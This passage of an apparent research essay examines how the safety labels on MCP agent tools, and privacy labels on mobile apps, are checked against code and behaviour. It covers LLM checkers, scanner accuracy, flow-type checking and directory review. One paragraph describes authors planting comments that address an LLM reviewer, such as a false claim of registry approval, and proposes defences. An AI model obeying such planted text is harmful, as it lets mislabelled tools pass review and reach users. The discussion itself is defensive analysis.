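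Arbitration decided 153 of the 400 cases (38.25%). The model flagged 250 tools under the reverse prompt and 97 under the direct one, a difference of exactly 153, so it must have flagged every disputed tool under the reverse prompt only. The arbitrator flagged 103 of those tools, 99 of them correctly, and cleared the other 50, five of them wrongly. More than half of the mismatches that DCIChecker found in this sample therefore depend on the arbitration prompt. That seems to me the most worrying part of the design, since the arbitrator reads the two competing explanations before it decides and could be swayed by the better-written one, though it was right in 144 of the 153 cases.

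The effect was much weaker on artificial mismatches. The researchers made 280 of these by having a language model alter good pairs and a person choose the best of three versions of each. On a test set of these and the 280 originals, the direct prompt alone reached 91.8% recall, and only 13.4% of the pairs went to arbitration. Artificial mismatches are apparently more obvious than real ones, so someone who tested a checker only on them might wrongly conclude that the wording of the question hardly matters.

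### Recall on tools as they occur

The 97.5% recall in the table overstates how much DCIChecker finds in practice, because the researchers oversampled the tools it had flagged. They drew 200 tools at random from the 1,907 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 from the 15,123 it had passed. Each flagged tool in the sample therefore represents about ten tools, and each passed tool about 76, so a missed mismatch should count about eight times as much as a correct flag.

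The hand check found 8 false alarms among the 200 flagged tools and 5 mismatches among the 200 that DCIChecker had passed. Scaling each half up to its true size gives:

- Real mismatches that DCIChecker flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- Real mismatches that it passed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- All real mismatches: 1,831 + 378 = 2,209, which is about 13% of the 17,030 tools
- Recall: 1,831 ÷ 2,209 ≈ 83%

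Precision stays at 96%, because the flagged half of the sample was already a fair sample of the flagged tools. Recall is uncertain because it depends on five tools. With the usual 95% interval around 5 in 200, recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%, and the true share of mismatches from about 12% to 16%. A larger sample of passed tools would narrow these ranges, but more flagged tools would hardly help.

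The same correction lowers the estimated performance of the single prompts more. The reverse prompt flagged 50 of the 200 tools that DCIChecker passed, which scales up to about 3,800 tools in the whole collection. Used alone on that collection, it would flag around 5,700 tools, a third of the total, and about 39% of the flags would be right. The direct prompt alone would find about 40% of the mismatches. The combination is therefore worth the extra computation, by a wider margin than the published comparison suggests. These figures come from one version of one model, so anyone who changes the model has to measure them again.

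### Comparing DCIChecker with other checkers

Shi and colleagues ran five other programs on the same tools. MCPDiFF also compares descriptions with code. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield are security scanners for MCP servers, while Semgrep and Bandit look for risky patterns in code of any kind.

| Checker | Found, of 197 real mismatches | Found, of 120 artificial undeclared side effects | Of which state mutations, of 40 |
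|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 192 | 119 | 39 |
| MCPDiFF (rebuilt) | 90 | 66 | 26 |
| Agent Scan | 50 | 26 | 12 |
| Bandit | 34 | 41 | 8 |
| MCP-Shield | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Semgrep | 5 | 10 | 1 |

DCIChecker's lead on the real tools is partly an artefact of the sample. The researchers sampled by DCIChecker's own verdicts, so the mismatches it misses make up 2.5% of the mismatches in the test but about 17% of those in the whole collection. A rival that was good at finding those mismatches would gain almost nothing in this test. The comparison also counts only mismatches found, so a program that flagged every tool would come first. The artificial mismatches favour DCIChecker too, because they follow the same seven definitions as its prompts. Even so, 192 against 90 is a big gap, and I doubt that a fairer sample would reverse the order.

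The MCPDiFF figures come from a rebuilt version, because Shi and colleagues found no public program they could run. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) created the original and applied it to 10,240 servers in *Don’t believe everything you read*. MCPDiFF traces chains of function calls, and a language model summarises what each chain does and which features the server's README and manifest files mention. The program then turns both sets of summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and scores how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers. By design, it ignores features that the author claims but the code lacks, which explains its weak result on overclaims.

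By this measure, 5,303 servers matched fully and 3,544 mostly. The other 1,393, about 13%, covered less than 80% of their code's features. The 13% given earlier counts tools rather than servers, so the match is a coincidence. The most relevant example is `zerops-mcp`. Its documentation describes a read-only GitHub integration, but its code contains an undocumented function, `updateUser`, that modifies user information.

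When MCPDiFF works out what a server does, it treats any function that no other function calls as an entry point, but such a function may be leftover code or a programmer's utility that no agent can reach. One of its high-risk cases, a function that kills processes, is in a framework for building MCP servers, so agents may well be unable to reach it. DCIChecker avoids the problem by starting from registered tools. The README is also the wrong text to check if the concern is what the agent sees, because the host passes on the tool descriptions and the README may never reach the model.

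### How many scanner alerts survive a second look

Most people who check MCP servers today use a security scanner, and manual checks of the scanners' alerts have been discouraging. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, ran eight public scanners on 37,288 servers that they could get running. Of these, 96.89% were flagged by at least one scanner and none by all eight. On average, any two scanners' sets of flagged servers overlapped by only 15.66% (servers flagged by both, divided by servers flagged by either).

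Two reviewers then examined the alerts on 100 of the flagged servers. They accepted an alert only if the evidence showed concrete vulnerable behaviour or an unsafe path that an attacker could reach. Average precision was 45.53%, with equal weight given to each of nine scanner configurations (one scanner has two modes). When all the sampled alerts are pooled, the reviewers accepted 276 of 685, or about 40%. They rejected alerts that pointed only to a broad capability, such as the ability to delete files. That ability isn't a vulnerability in itself, but a label checker should report it on a tool marked read-only.

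The scanners with the most accurate alerts missed the largest number of vulnerable servers. For Lasso Security's mcp-gateway, 31 of 32 sampled alerts were correct, but it missed all 35 of the servers it scanned that had publicly known vulnerabilities. MCPScan, which reads source code, found 26 of 35, but 56 of 123 alerts were correct. Shi and colleagues' direct and reverse prompts produced the same trade-off within a single model.

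Cisco's MCP Scanner is the best-known product in this group. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes it as combining rules with semantic analysis to detect problems such as poisoned descriptions and over-privileged tools. Chen and colleagues tested it in a set-up where it read only the descriptions and argument formats that a server sends out, and 17 of its 69 sampled alerts were correct. A scanner used this way can flag a suspicious description but cannot compare it with the code. In one typical false alarm, a scanner of this kind reported leaked credentials because an argument was named "token", although the field was only for user input.

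*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests the same Cisco product in its offline, rules-only mode, on sessions where an attacker might have tampered with an MCP server. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered sessions and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. This is partly because some attackers changed only the tool's logic, which the scanner doesn't inspect. It would also miss code that deletes files if the author left a harmless description on it.

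Two other studies suggest that the trouble isn't specific to these products. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that 56% of a pattern-matching scanner's findings were correct when checked against 414 hand-made labels. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true figure may be a little higher. The study uses the error rate of each class of finding to correct its estimates of how common the problems are, and more surveys of MCP servers could do the same. *After the Party* (2026) examines the OpenClaw agent's catalogue of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Three scanners covered 61,990 of the same listings and disagreed on 23,702 (38%). The static analyser rarely flagged a harmless skill but caught only about 22% of the bad ones.

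### From descriptions to the four hints

DCIChecker checks only prose descriptions, not the four hints, so its 13% figure doesn't estimate how many hints are false. Suppose a tool's description is "Deletes files older than thirty days", the code does that, and a template has set `readOnlyHint` to true. DCIChecker would find the description and code consistent, but a host that trusts the hint would let the agent delete the files without prompting the user. Conversely, a tool with a careless description and no hints could count as a mismatch even though its author made no false claim of safety to the host.

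The seven kinds of mismatch cover the hints unevenly. State mutation, which the prompts define as lasting changes "when description implies read-only", is close to a false `readOnlyHint`. Data leakage covers only part of `openWorldHint`, because it concerns sensitive data going out, and a tool that only fetches a web page also interacts with an open world. No kind of mismatch corresponds to idempotence or to the difference between adding and overwriting data, which `destructiveHint` depends on.

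No published study seems to have measured how often each of the four hints is false. Trofimov and Novikov's census covers only what authors declare, and they note that measuring the gap between annotation and behaviour requires analysing the implementation. They expect some tools to behave more safely than their annotations indicate, since a tool may guard against duplicate actions internally even if its author never set `idempotentHint`.

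Yao and colleagues come closest to auditing declared hints. When their models recorded which confirmation step a server's code required, one possible answer was that the author had only set `destructiveHint` to true. This answer pairs a declared hint with a reading of the code. But the study was about which destructive calls run without approval. A full audit of hints would also have to cover tools that only add data or only read, and the claims about repeated calls and contact with outside systems.

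A registry could adapt DCIChecker for such an audit without much redesign. It would replace the description with the hint and the registry's published rule for what counts as a change, and ask about each hint separately in both directions. I would keep the arbitration but treat the result as a lead to check. When the model flags a read-only tool, its explanation should name the line that writes, and the registry can then run the tool to try to produce a witness. When the model finds nothing, the label is still strictly unresolved, because the model may have missed an effect or the effect may be in a library or plugin that the program never collected.

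A deceptive author can also try to mislead a language model by putting text addressed to the reviewer in the code, such as a comment claiming that the registry has already approved a function. Conventional analysers don't face this risk. In their coding guide, Yao and colleagues instructed their models to treat code as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside it. The prompts that Shi and colleagues published for DCIChecker contain no such warning. Because a warning may not always work, a registry could also run the check a second time with comments and docstrings removed, and send the tool to a human reviewer if the verdict changes.

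## How mobile app stores check what developers declare

Nobody seems to have measured how often MCP's hints are false, but researchers have measured several times how often the privacy labels on mobile apps are. Apple and Google require developers to fill in a form about the data each app collects, and they show the answers to people deciding whether to install it. Like an effect label, a privacy label is an author's statement about their own code.

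A store can ask the developer for little more than the compiled app and analyse that. Stores have long looked for malware this way, but Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014) noted in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* that every major store had approved Trojans, apps with a hidden harmful function. A store can also publish whatever the developer declares, as Apple and Google do with privacy labels. Or it can require a declaration and check it against the code, and Ernst and colleagues built a system for this.

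### Apple's labels and what apps send

Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020 and states that it has not verified them. Developers choose from 32 kinds of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as third-party advertising. Apple counts data as collected only when the app sends it off the phone in a way that gives the developer or a partner lasting access.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels with what apps send. The program, also called Lalaine, installs an app on an iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed and taps through its screens for three minutes. During that time it records the app's network traffic and the values that the phone's system functions return to the app. If the phone's advertising identifier appears in a request to a server, the app has collected a device ID. A trained classifier then infers the purpose from clues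 such as who owns the server and which library made the call.

Of the 5,102 apps that Lalaine could fully test, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match what the app did. Of these, 3,281 sent data that the developer hadn't declared, 1,628 used data for purposes that conflicted with the declared ones, and 677 had labels that listed only some of the purposes. Some apps had more than one kind of mismatch. In 347 cases, the developer had declared "app functionality" for data that the app used for advertising.

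The 67% covers only apps the researchers picked because their code calls sensitive system functions or their label disagrees with the privacy policy, so it isn't an estimate for the whole store. Lalaine also misses many mismatches. Four students explored every screen of 81 randomly chosen apps by hand and found 122 mismatches in 64 of them. Lalaine reported 75, and about nine in ten of these were correct. The paper reports a recall of 60.6%, though 67 correct reports out of 122 would be 55%. Many of the misses were in apps that require a login code sent by email or phone. Automated tests of agent tools would hit the same obstacle, since fewer than half of Afsar's 400 servers started without credentials.

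In 2,346 of the apps that sent undeclared data, the label and the app's privacy policy both left the data out. A store that only compared the two would have found nothing wrong. A registry that compared a tool's hints with its description and never looked at the code would likewise miss any effect that both left out.

### Google's labels, measured in two ways

Google Play's privacy labels, called the Data Safety section, became compulsory in July 2022. Most studies compare these labels with the apps' privacy policies. Stopper and Caltrider (2023) did this by hand for the Mozilla Foundation in *See No Evil*, covering the 20 most popular paid apps and the 20 most popular free ones. Mozilla called the labels false or misleading for nearly 80% of the apps, and MediaPost's *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies* reports that only six earned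 the grade "OK".

Larger studies use language models to read the policies. In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) covered popular games and a smaller set of other apps. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) has the most recent data, from apps collected in August and September 2025. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) instead ran the apps, much as Xiao and colleagues did on iPhones.

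| Study | Android apps | Label compared with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopper and Caltrider | 40 | Privacy policy | Nearly 80% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 | Behaviour when run | 81% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 games | Privacy policy | Nearly 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other apps | Privacy policy | 61% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 | Privacy policy | Over 90% |

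These rates differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Khatun and Bello looked at 14 categories of data and counted an app if its label and policy disagreed on any of them. Within individual categories, the label and policy disagreed on collection in 33% of cases and on sharing in 31%. Measurement errors can also inflate the share of apps counted. If a language model misread 5% of the categories at random, it would find at least one false mismatch in about half of all consistent apps (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

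The 81% also depends on what counts as a discrepancy. Google doesn't require developers to declare data that an app processes only on the phone, or data that it passes to a company processing it on the developer's behalf. Arkalakis and colleagues regard such exemptions as loopholes and count any undeclared access or sharing as a discrepancy, so some of the developers in the 81% may have followed Google's rules. By their count, 69.2% of apps had incomplete labels for collection and 43.1% for sharing.

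Comparing a label with a policy also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Khatun and Bello found that labels omitted collected data listed in the policy more often than the reverse (23.7% of cases against 9.5%). But developers often reuse policies. Silva and colleagues describe three solitaire games from one developer, with more than 10 million downloads, whose labels list only device identifiers. Their policy also lists GPS location and user accounts. The developer may have left these off the labels or copied the policy from another app.

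Silva and colleagues therefore also analysed the games' code for operations that could request sensitive data. The labels covered 36.4% of these potential requests and the policies 66.8%. Some of the requests may never happen, so some of the omissions may be harmless.

Smaller studies name specific apps. *Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023) reports that the chat app Kik sent out location data and the travel app Omio sent out national ID data, neither of which was declared. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024), an analysis of 20 apps, found that the messaging app Signal under-reported its data collection and Instagram over-reported it. Developers can therefore declare too little or too much, as tool authors can with effect labels.

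### Why honest developers mislabel

Much of the code in a mobile app comes from other companies' software development kits (SDKs) for advertising, analytics or notifications. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of discrepancies to SDKs and 41% to the app's own code. In the games that Xiao and colleagues tested, 97% of the omitted data went to third parties. Both stores hold developers responsible for what SDKs do, even though developers may never have read the SDKs' code.

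Some SDK companies publish guides on how to fill in the privacy label. Xiao and colleagues found guides for 18 of the 30 most popular SDKs. When they compared the guides with the SDKs' network traffic, 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. The analytics company Flurry, for example, didn't tell developers to declare location, although its SDK collected precise location from 76 apps. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, told developers that it collected only coarse location, but its server received precise GPS coordinates. Apple counts coordinates as precise if they have three or more decimal places, and the researchers suggest that AppsFlyer may have misunderstood the term. A developer who followed either guide would have published a false label.

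The categories themselves also cause mistakes. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) quotes a developer who declared no data collection because the app gathered only "anonymous" analytics through Google's Firebase service. That developer probably thought of personal data as names and addresses. Even specialists disagree about the categories. Two members of Arkalakis's team independently matched Google's labels to 295 Android system functions that the apps in their study had called. They agreed fully on 242 (82%). For 44 of the others, one thought the function needed a label and the other didn't.

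Other mistakes come from how developers fill in the forms. One developer told Khandelwal and colleagues that an unticked checkbox had interrupted the process and left the form incomplete. Some labels are contradictory, stating that the app collects no data but encrypts the data it sends. Many small businesses order apps from companies that generate them from templates, so the business may never see the form. Xiao and colleagues traced 133 mislabelled apps to nine such companies. All 15 of those from Appy Pie were labelled "Data Not Collected".

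Ignorance doesn't explain every case, though. OneSignal, a notification service, receives the data that the developer's code explicitly passes to it, yet it was the service provider behind the most mislabelled apps (250). One of these, a trade union's app, sent it social security numbers. Xiao and colleagues also found 169 apps that passed sensitive data through the phone's browser, where Apple's rules may not require a declaration. A store can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the developer was careless or dishonest.

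### Whether labels got better

There is little evidence that the stores' rules led developers to correct their labels. Arkalakis and colleagues followed apps for a year after Google made the section compulsory, and the problems persisted. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (Teo, Bai and Dong, 2024) examined 158 of the libraries and found that over 30% had no privacy policy and 37% of the rest collected more data than they should. The latest versions 12 months later showed no improvement.

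Direct contact may work better. Developers who explained their mistakes to Khandelwal and colleagues also said they planned to update their forms, but plans are weaker evidence than corrected labels. A store could test this by warning a random half of the developers whose labels failed a check, then comparing the labels of both halves a few months later.

The stores have barely changed who does the checking. The Record, covering the Mozilla study, reported that Google takes no responsibility for what developers declare. Google removed Play's list of app permissions, which it generates automatically from a file inside each app, but restored it after developers objected. The list now appears alongside the developer's own declarations. According to Khatun and Bello, nobody systematically checks Google's labels against the apps' behaviour. Silva and colleagues add that regulators usually act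 only after users complain.

### Checking a declaration against the source code

Ernst and colleagues designed a store in which the developer does part of the verification. The developer already knows what the code is meant to do, whereas a reviewer would have to work it out from scratch. The store therefore asks for two things. One is a flow policy, a list of the places that each kind of information may go. An app that saves voice recordings to a file would need only one line:

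RECORD_AUDIO → FILESYSTEM

The policy lists the allowed flows and forbids all others. It averaged six lines in the researchers' experiments. The developer also supplies the source code, with annotations on the data types specifying where each value may come from and where it may go. This took about six annotations per 100 lines of code, since the checker can infer most of the rest.

The store trusts neither document. Its checker, the Information Flow Type-checker, tests whether the annotations describe the code correctly and whether the policy allows every flow in them. Suppose the voice recorder secretly uploads its recordings. If the annotations mention only the file system, the checker finds the recording in a network call and reports an error. If the developer adds the network to the annotations, the checker reports a flow that the policy doesn't allow. If the developer adds that flow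 to the policy too, the app passes the checker, but a human auditor sees a two-line policy that lets a voice recorder send audio to the internet.

This is the subset rule from earlier, with flows in place of effects. The checker over-approximates, so if its assumptions hold, an app that passes has no flows outside its policy. One assumption is that the researchers correctly annotated 10,470 functions in Android's standard library. The checker also rejects apps that load code while they run, which closes the gap that the `find_invoice` plugin exploited.

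Over-approximation produces false alarms. For example, the checker assumes that a database query could return anything, even if the query only ever returns public data. The developer can override such a warning but has to justify it in writing. Code can also leak a secret without sending it directly. A program could count up through every possible card number and send the counter only when it equals the user's card number. The checker therefore flags each condition that depends on sensitive data.

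The auditor reads the app's description, writes their own flow policy, compares it with the developer's, and then reviews the written justifications and flagged conditions. Two graduate students new to the system audited 11 apps this way, with 9,437 lines of code in total. They took 269 minutes, or about half an hour per 1,000 lines, and spent about a third of that time on the policies. They rejected the one malicious app and accepted the others. They reported that many flows surprised them at first but proved necessary, and they asked for clearer rules on what to accept.

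### The red-team test

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested the checker by hiring five companies to build apps that would get past it. The companies' 20 staff had the checker's source code and the researchers' analysis of its weaknesses, and they saw the results of early rounds. They delivered 72 apps, 57 of them malicious. Of the malicious apps, 47 did their harm through an information flow, and the checker caught 45 of these (96%). One of the 47 was a game that had plausible reasons to read the user's photos and to use the internet, but it uploaded the photos.

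The two misses were apps that were supposed to encrypt data before releasing it, a condition that the policy language couldn't express. The other ten malicious apps caused harm unrelated to information flow, such as a backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 82%, but 45 of 57 is 79%.

The companies supplied no policies or annotations, so the test measured the checker in its makers' hands, without the cooperation that the design relies on. For two of the five batches, DARPA also hired a control team with similar experience, who used ordinary analysis tools:

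| Batch | Control team | Ernst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 9.5 hours per app, 60% classified correctly | 42 minutes per app, 80% |
| Fifth | 2.3 hours per app, 63% | 1.25 hours per app, 75% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because most of the apps were malicious. A reviewer who rejected all 72 would have been right 79% of the time, though of no use to a store. The saving in time is more convincing. The checker also found exploitable flaws that the companies hadn't known about in eight apps, so it can catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate abuse.

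The design requires more work from developers than a form does. In a preliminary trial, pairs of students new to the system needed 15 hours on average to learn it and annotate an unfamiliar app of 1,000 to 1,500 lines. Ernst and colleagues accept that ordinary stores and their developers may not want the design, and propose it for companies, governments and hospitals.

### What changes when a tool acts on the world

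A flow policy for `find_invoice`, the invoice tool from earlier, would include these lines:

- customer → DATABASE
- currency → INTERNET (rate company)
- DATABASE → result
- INTERNET (rate company) → result

In one respect this is more informative than MCP's hints, since the developer would have to add a line if a later version also sent customers' names to the rate company. But the first line covers two operations, because the customer's name goes to the database both as a search term in the `SELECT` and as a saved row in the `INSERT`. Removing the `INSERT` would make the tool read-only without changing the policy.

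A registry could fix this by treating queries, insertions, deletions and payments as separate destinations. Ernst and colleagues found it easy to add 26 kinds of source and destination to Android's 145 permissions. With suitable destinations, their approach could check `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and the literal reading of `destructiveHint`. It would not be enough for `idempotentHint`, because a tool that charges a customer once per order and one that charges again on every retry can send the same data to the same payment company.

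Running the code is also riskier for tools than for apps. Researchers can let thousands of apps transmit a test phone's data with little harm, but testing a payment tool requires a test account, and testing a deletion tool requires a copy of the data. Apps on a phone are also easier to observe than remote tools. Xiao and colleagues didn't check whether companies link data to a user's identity, because this usually happens on the company's servers. All of a remote MCP server's code runs on somebody else's machine, so a checker that has access only to the requests and responses can't confirm that a record is unchanged.

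The findings about libraries also apply to agent tools, which often rely on packages for payments, cloud storage or analytics. One analytics call inside a package can make a tool's closed-world label false. Since 14 of the 18 SDK guides were unreliable, a registry shouldn't depend on package authors' descriptions. It could analyse each version of a popular package once and reuse the result for every tool that includes it.

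MCP has one advantage over the app stores' forms because its hints have pessimistic defaults, so an author who isn't sure what a tool does can leave them out. Google's form has no such defaults, and developers must submit it even if they aren't sure what an SDK collects. A directory that requires all four hints should tell authors to choose the pessimistic value whenever they don't know. Otherwise, it will push them into the kind of guess that made so many privacy labels wrong.

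## How directories of agent tools review effect labels

Apple and Google publish developers' privacy labels mostly without checking them. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require effect labels on the agent tools in their directories and review each submission before users see it. OpenAI lists plugins, which can include MCP servers, for ChatGPT and for its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists MCP servers, which it calls "connectors".

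### From upload to listing at OpenAI

A developer who follows OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* goes through these steps:

1. The developer verifies their identity, uploads the plugin's package, gives the MCP server's web address and proves control of the domain by hosting a token there.
2. OpenAI scans the server. The scan requests the tool list, as a host would, and copies the names, descriptions, argument formats and hints. The developer then sees any problems listed tool by tool.
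3. The developer supplies five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video. If the server needs a login, the developer also provides a test account with sample data.
4. OpenAI reviews the submission and approves or rejects it. After approval, the developer chooses when to publish.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require an explicit true or false for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on every tool, so an author can't leave a field out and rely on MCP's pessimistic default. `idempotentHint` is optional.

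OpenAI used to require a written justification for each hint as well. It announced in a forum post, *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, that the form would refuse submissions without one. *Unable to Submit MCP Connector for Review*, a forum thread, describes a server with 236 tools and therefore 708 justification fields. The developer filled them all, but the form still reported a missing field. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement, although other parts of its documentation still refer to justifications.

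The loss is probably small, since a justification was only a second statement by the same author. Developers could also have a coding agent write it. OpenAI's *chatgpt-app-submission* (2026), a set of instructions for such agents, tells them to read the tool's real implementation, follow calls into other modules, and not guess from the tool's name. This may be the closest the process comes to comparing a label with code, because the developer's agent has the code and OpenAI doesn't ask for it. But the developer runs the check and can ignore the result.

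In August 2026, OpenAI's collected documentation, *Plugins*, called incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection". The current guidelines no longer include that phrase and instead say that a developer can appeal if the automated review flags a hint. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still lists hints that don't appear to match a tool's behaviour among the common reasons for rejection. OpenAI also doesn't want hints to overstate a tool's effects, so if a server sets `readOnlyHint` to false on a tool that only reads, the developer has to correct the hint and have the server scanned again.

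### The conventions OpenAI has chosen

OpenAI has published its own rules for when a tool author may set each of the three hints to its safe value. A tool isn't read-only if it saves something lasting, starts a job, queues work or sends anything out. `find_invoice` saves the search, so its read-only label would again be false. OpenAI's review requirements, but not its guidelines, also say that a tool that writes logs isn't read-only. A reviewer who took that literally would reject almost every read-only label.

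For `destructiveHint`, OpenAI combines the two readings of MCP's wording, so a tool may set the hint to false only if it adds data and does nothing irreversible. Sending an email that can't be recalled is therefore destructive, and so is an overwrite, even if it can be undone. The rule also applies if the harm occurs only in one mode or through a default parameter. This is stricter than either reading alone and seems closer to what a person would want from a confirmation prompt.

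OpenAI has had more trouble with `openWorldHint`, and developers noticed.

### What developers report from the forum

The following cases come from OpenAI's developer forum. People mostly post there when something has gone wrong, so the threads show where the process can fail but not how often it does.

In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, ManuelDario's app had been rejected five times. One of its tools created or retrieved a checkout link from a payment provider, without placing an order or charging anyone. A forum adviser told him to mark the tool read-only, saying it created and changed no data. But the tool may create a checkout session at the provider, and if that session persists, it is hard to distinguish from the lasting artifacts OpenAI now counts as changes. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim described a similar tool that created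 a session on the company's own backend. After a rejection, the developer concluded that the read-only label was the mistake and planned to change it to false.

The two threads also contain different advice on the "open world" hint. ManuelDario's adviser recommended setting it to true for any connection outside the local sandbox, including an external API. In Hyunje_kim's thread, someone who appears to work on the review process conceded that the hint "isn't super well-defined" and tied it to effects that people other than the current user can see. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* had a third version, which covered only tools that write and depended on whether they could change publicly visible parts of the internet. Under the current guidelines, the hint is true when a tool interacts with public or open-ended entities, and may be false for a tool confined to a private account or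 workspace, wherever that is hosted.

Applied to three ordinary tools, the four rules give these values:

| Rule | Search the web | Message colleagues in a private Slack workspace | Update the user's own record at an outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to ManuelDario | true | true | true |
| Reply to Hyunje_kim | false | true | false |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | not covered | false | false |
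| OpenAI, current | true | may be false | may be false |

The answers vary within every column. The current rule would probably also accept `openWorldHint: false` on `find_invoice`, since a single exchange-rate service is hardly open-ended. The same label was false under the stricter boundary used earlier, which included only the machines and accounts that the operator controls. A host that relies on a reviewed label therefore needs the directory's rule as well as the label's value.

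Rejections that didn't name the faulty tool made this worse. ManuelDario twice received the same notice that one or more tools had hints that didn't appear to match their behaviour, and responded by marking every tool open-world. In the thread under OpenAI's announcement, a developer on his fourth rejection complained that he had to guess which tool the reviewers meant and then wait one to two weeks for the next answer. If developers change labels until a submission passes, the final values reflect the review more than the tools, just as values from a template reflect the template more than the tools.

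OpenAI now shows automated findings for each tool, along with the definition it evaluated, which should remove much of the guessing. The review team still sends rejections by email.

Another developer in that thread, rejected over test cases, found no log entries suggesting that anyone had tested his server. His logs may have been incomplete, and one report can't show what reviewers usually do. OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

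### Anthropic's connector directory

According to Anthropic, tools marked read-only can run in Claude without confirmation for each call, while tools marked destructive always prompt the user. The company requires a title on every tool, `readOnlyHint: true` on tools that only read, and `destructiveHint: true` on tools that modify or delete data. It doesn't make clear how to label a tool that only adds data. In its directory policy, Anthropic asks for "all applicable annotations" but singles out only the title and these two hints.

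Missing labels are easy for a program to find. The submission portal flags them, and in a help page from April 2026 Anthropic listed them as the most common problem, accounting for 30% of rejections. That figure doesn't measure how many labels were false.

Anthropic automatically scans every submission for compliance with its policy and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then choose connectors it considers highly useful and put them through "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. Passing requires, among other things, that each tool return a successful response to valid input. This checks whether the tool works, so a tool marked read-only that returns the right answer but also writes a record would pass this test unless the reviewer looked for the record.

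Community connectors may get no such test. In the portal, developers confirm that they have run every tool themselves, and Anthropic tells them that a reviewer will email them for test access if the listing goes to Verified review. If a Community connector requires a login, the automatic scan therefore probably covers its labels and descriptions but not what its tools do to an account. Tools run the same way under either listing, so a read-only label on a Community connector's tool can remove the confirmation prompt even if nobody outside the developer's company has tested the tool.

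Both companies have a rule that makes labels easier to check. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both safe and unsafe web requests, such as a single `api_request` tool that can fetch or delete depending on an argument, and requires the developer to split it into separate tools. OpenAI similarly forbids a generic tool that carries out operations the developer hasn't listed individually for review. The only accurate label for a tool that can do anything is the most pessimistic one. Once the developer splits it, the tool that only reads data can be labeled read-only, and a reviewer can test that label separately.

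### The official registry and other catalogues

The official MCP registry doesn't check labels because it doesn't hold any. *Same Name, Different Server* examined 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the format has no place for them. A record contains things like a description, the packages to install and the addresses of remote servers.

Some catalogues check where a server came from. *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, a blog post by the vendor Stacklok, mentions a curated registry that verifies provenance. Such a check can show who published a package, which helps when something goes wrong, but a known publisher can still mislabel a tool.

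| | OpenAI directory | Anthropic directory | Official MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels required | Three hints, each true or false, on every tool | A title and the applicable read-only or destructive hint | None |
| Checks before listing | Automated scan, then a review that can use test cases and a test account | Automated scan, plus a functional test of each tool for Verified listings | None of the tools' labels |
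| Published about the checks | Rules, steps and common reasons for rejection | Rules, steps and the share of rejections due to missing labels | Not applicable |

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's documentation for submitters gives the number of labels that reviewers tested by running a tool, or the number they found to be false. These figures would help a host decide how far to trust a reviewed label. They would also be fairly easy to produce, since reviewers could record the calls they make and the changes they observe.

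### Reviewing a server from the outside

Analysing `find_invoice` required its code, which directory reviewers usually don't have. Afsar counted 12,004 remote-only servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, or 49.7% of the total. The publisher runs these servers and users reach them over the network, with no package to install. The share was 42.6% on 14 July, but he points out that two counts can't establish a trend. Some remote-only servers may also have public source code, but a reviewer would have to take the operator's word that the server runs that code.

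The limit is stricter in the directories that require labels. Anthropic now accepts local servers only inside plugins. OpenAI asks developers to expose local servers at a public web address or wait, except for plugins that it approves for desktop use. Neither company lists the server's source code among the materials for review. As a result, the directories that examine labels most closely can't see the code of most servers they review.

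Reviewers can still refute some labels by making trial calls. Suppose `find_invoice` runs on the accounting company's machines. A reviewer uses it to search for a customer's invoices in euros, then signs in to the company's website with the test account. If the search appears in a list of recent searches, the trial call has shown that the read-only label is false. If the company shows that list only to administrators, the reviewer can't see it and the label stays unresolved.

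The request to the rate company is harder to detect, because the accounting company's machines send it. If a tool accepts an address as an argument, the reviewer can supply one they control and watch for a message or web request to arrive. `find_invoice` accepts only a customer and a currency, so that method won't detect the request.

Reviewers can also run the two-call test for idempotence without access to the code. They can call a `create_invoice` tool twice and count the invoices, although they can't easily make a call fail halfway. OpenAI asks that tools be safe to retry where possible, or else indicate that repeated calls may have repeated effects. Its reviewers therefore have a reason to run the test, even though they may have no `idempotentHint` to compare with the result.

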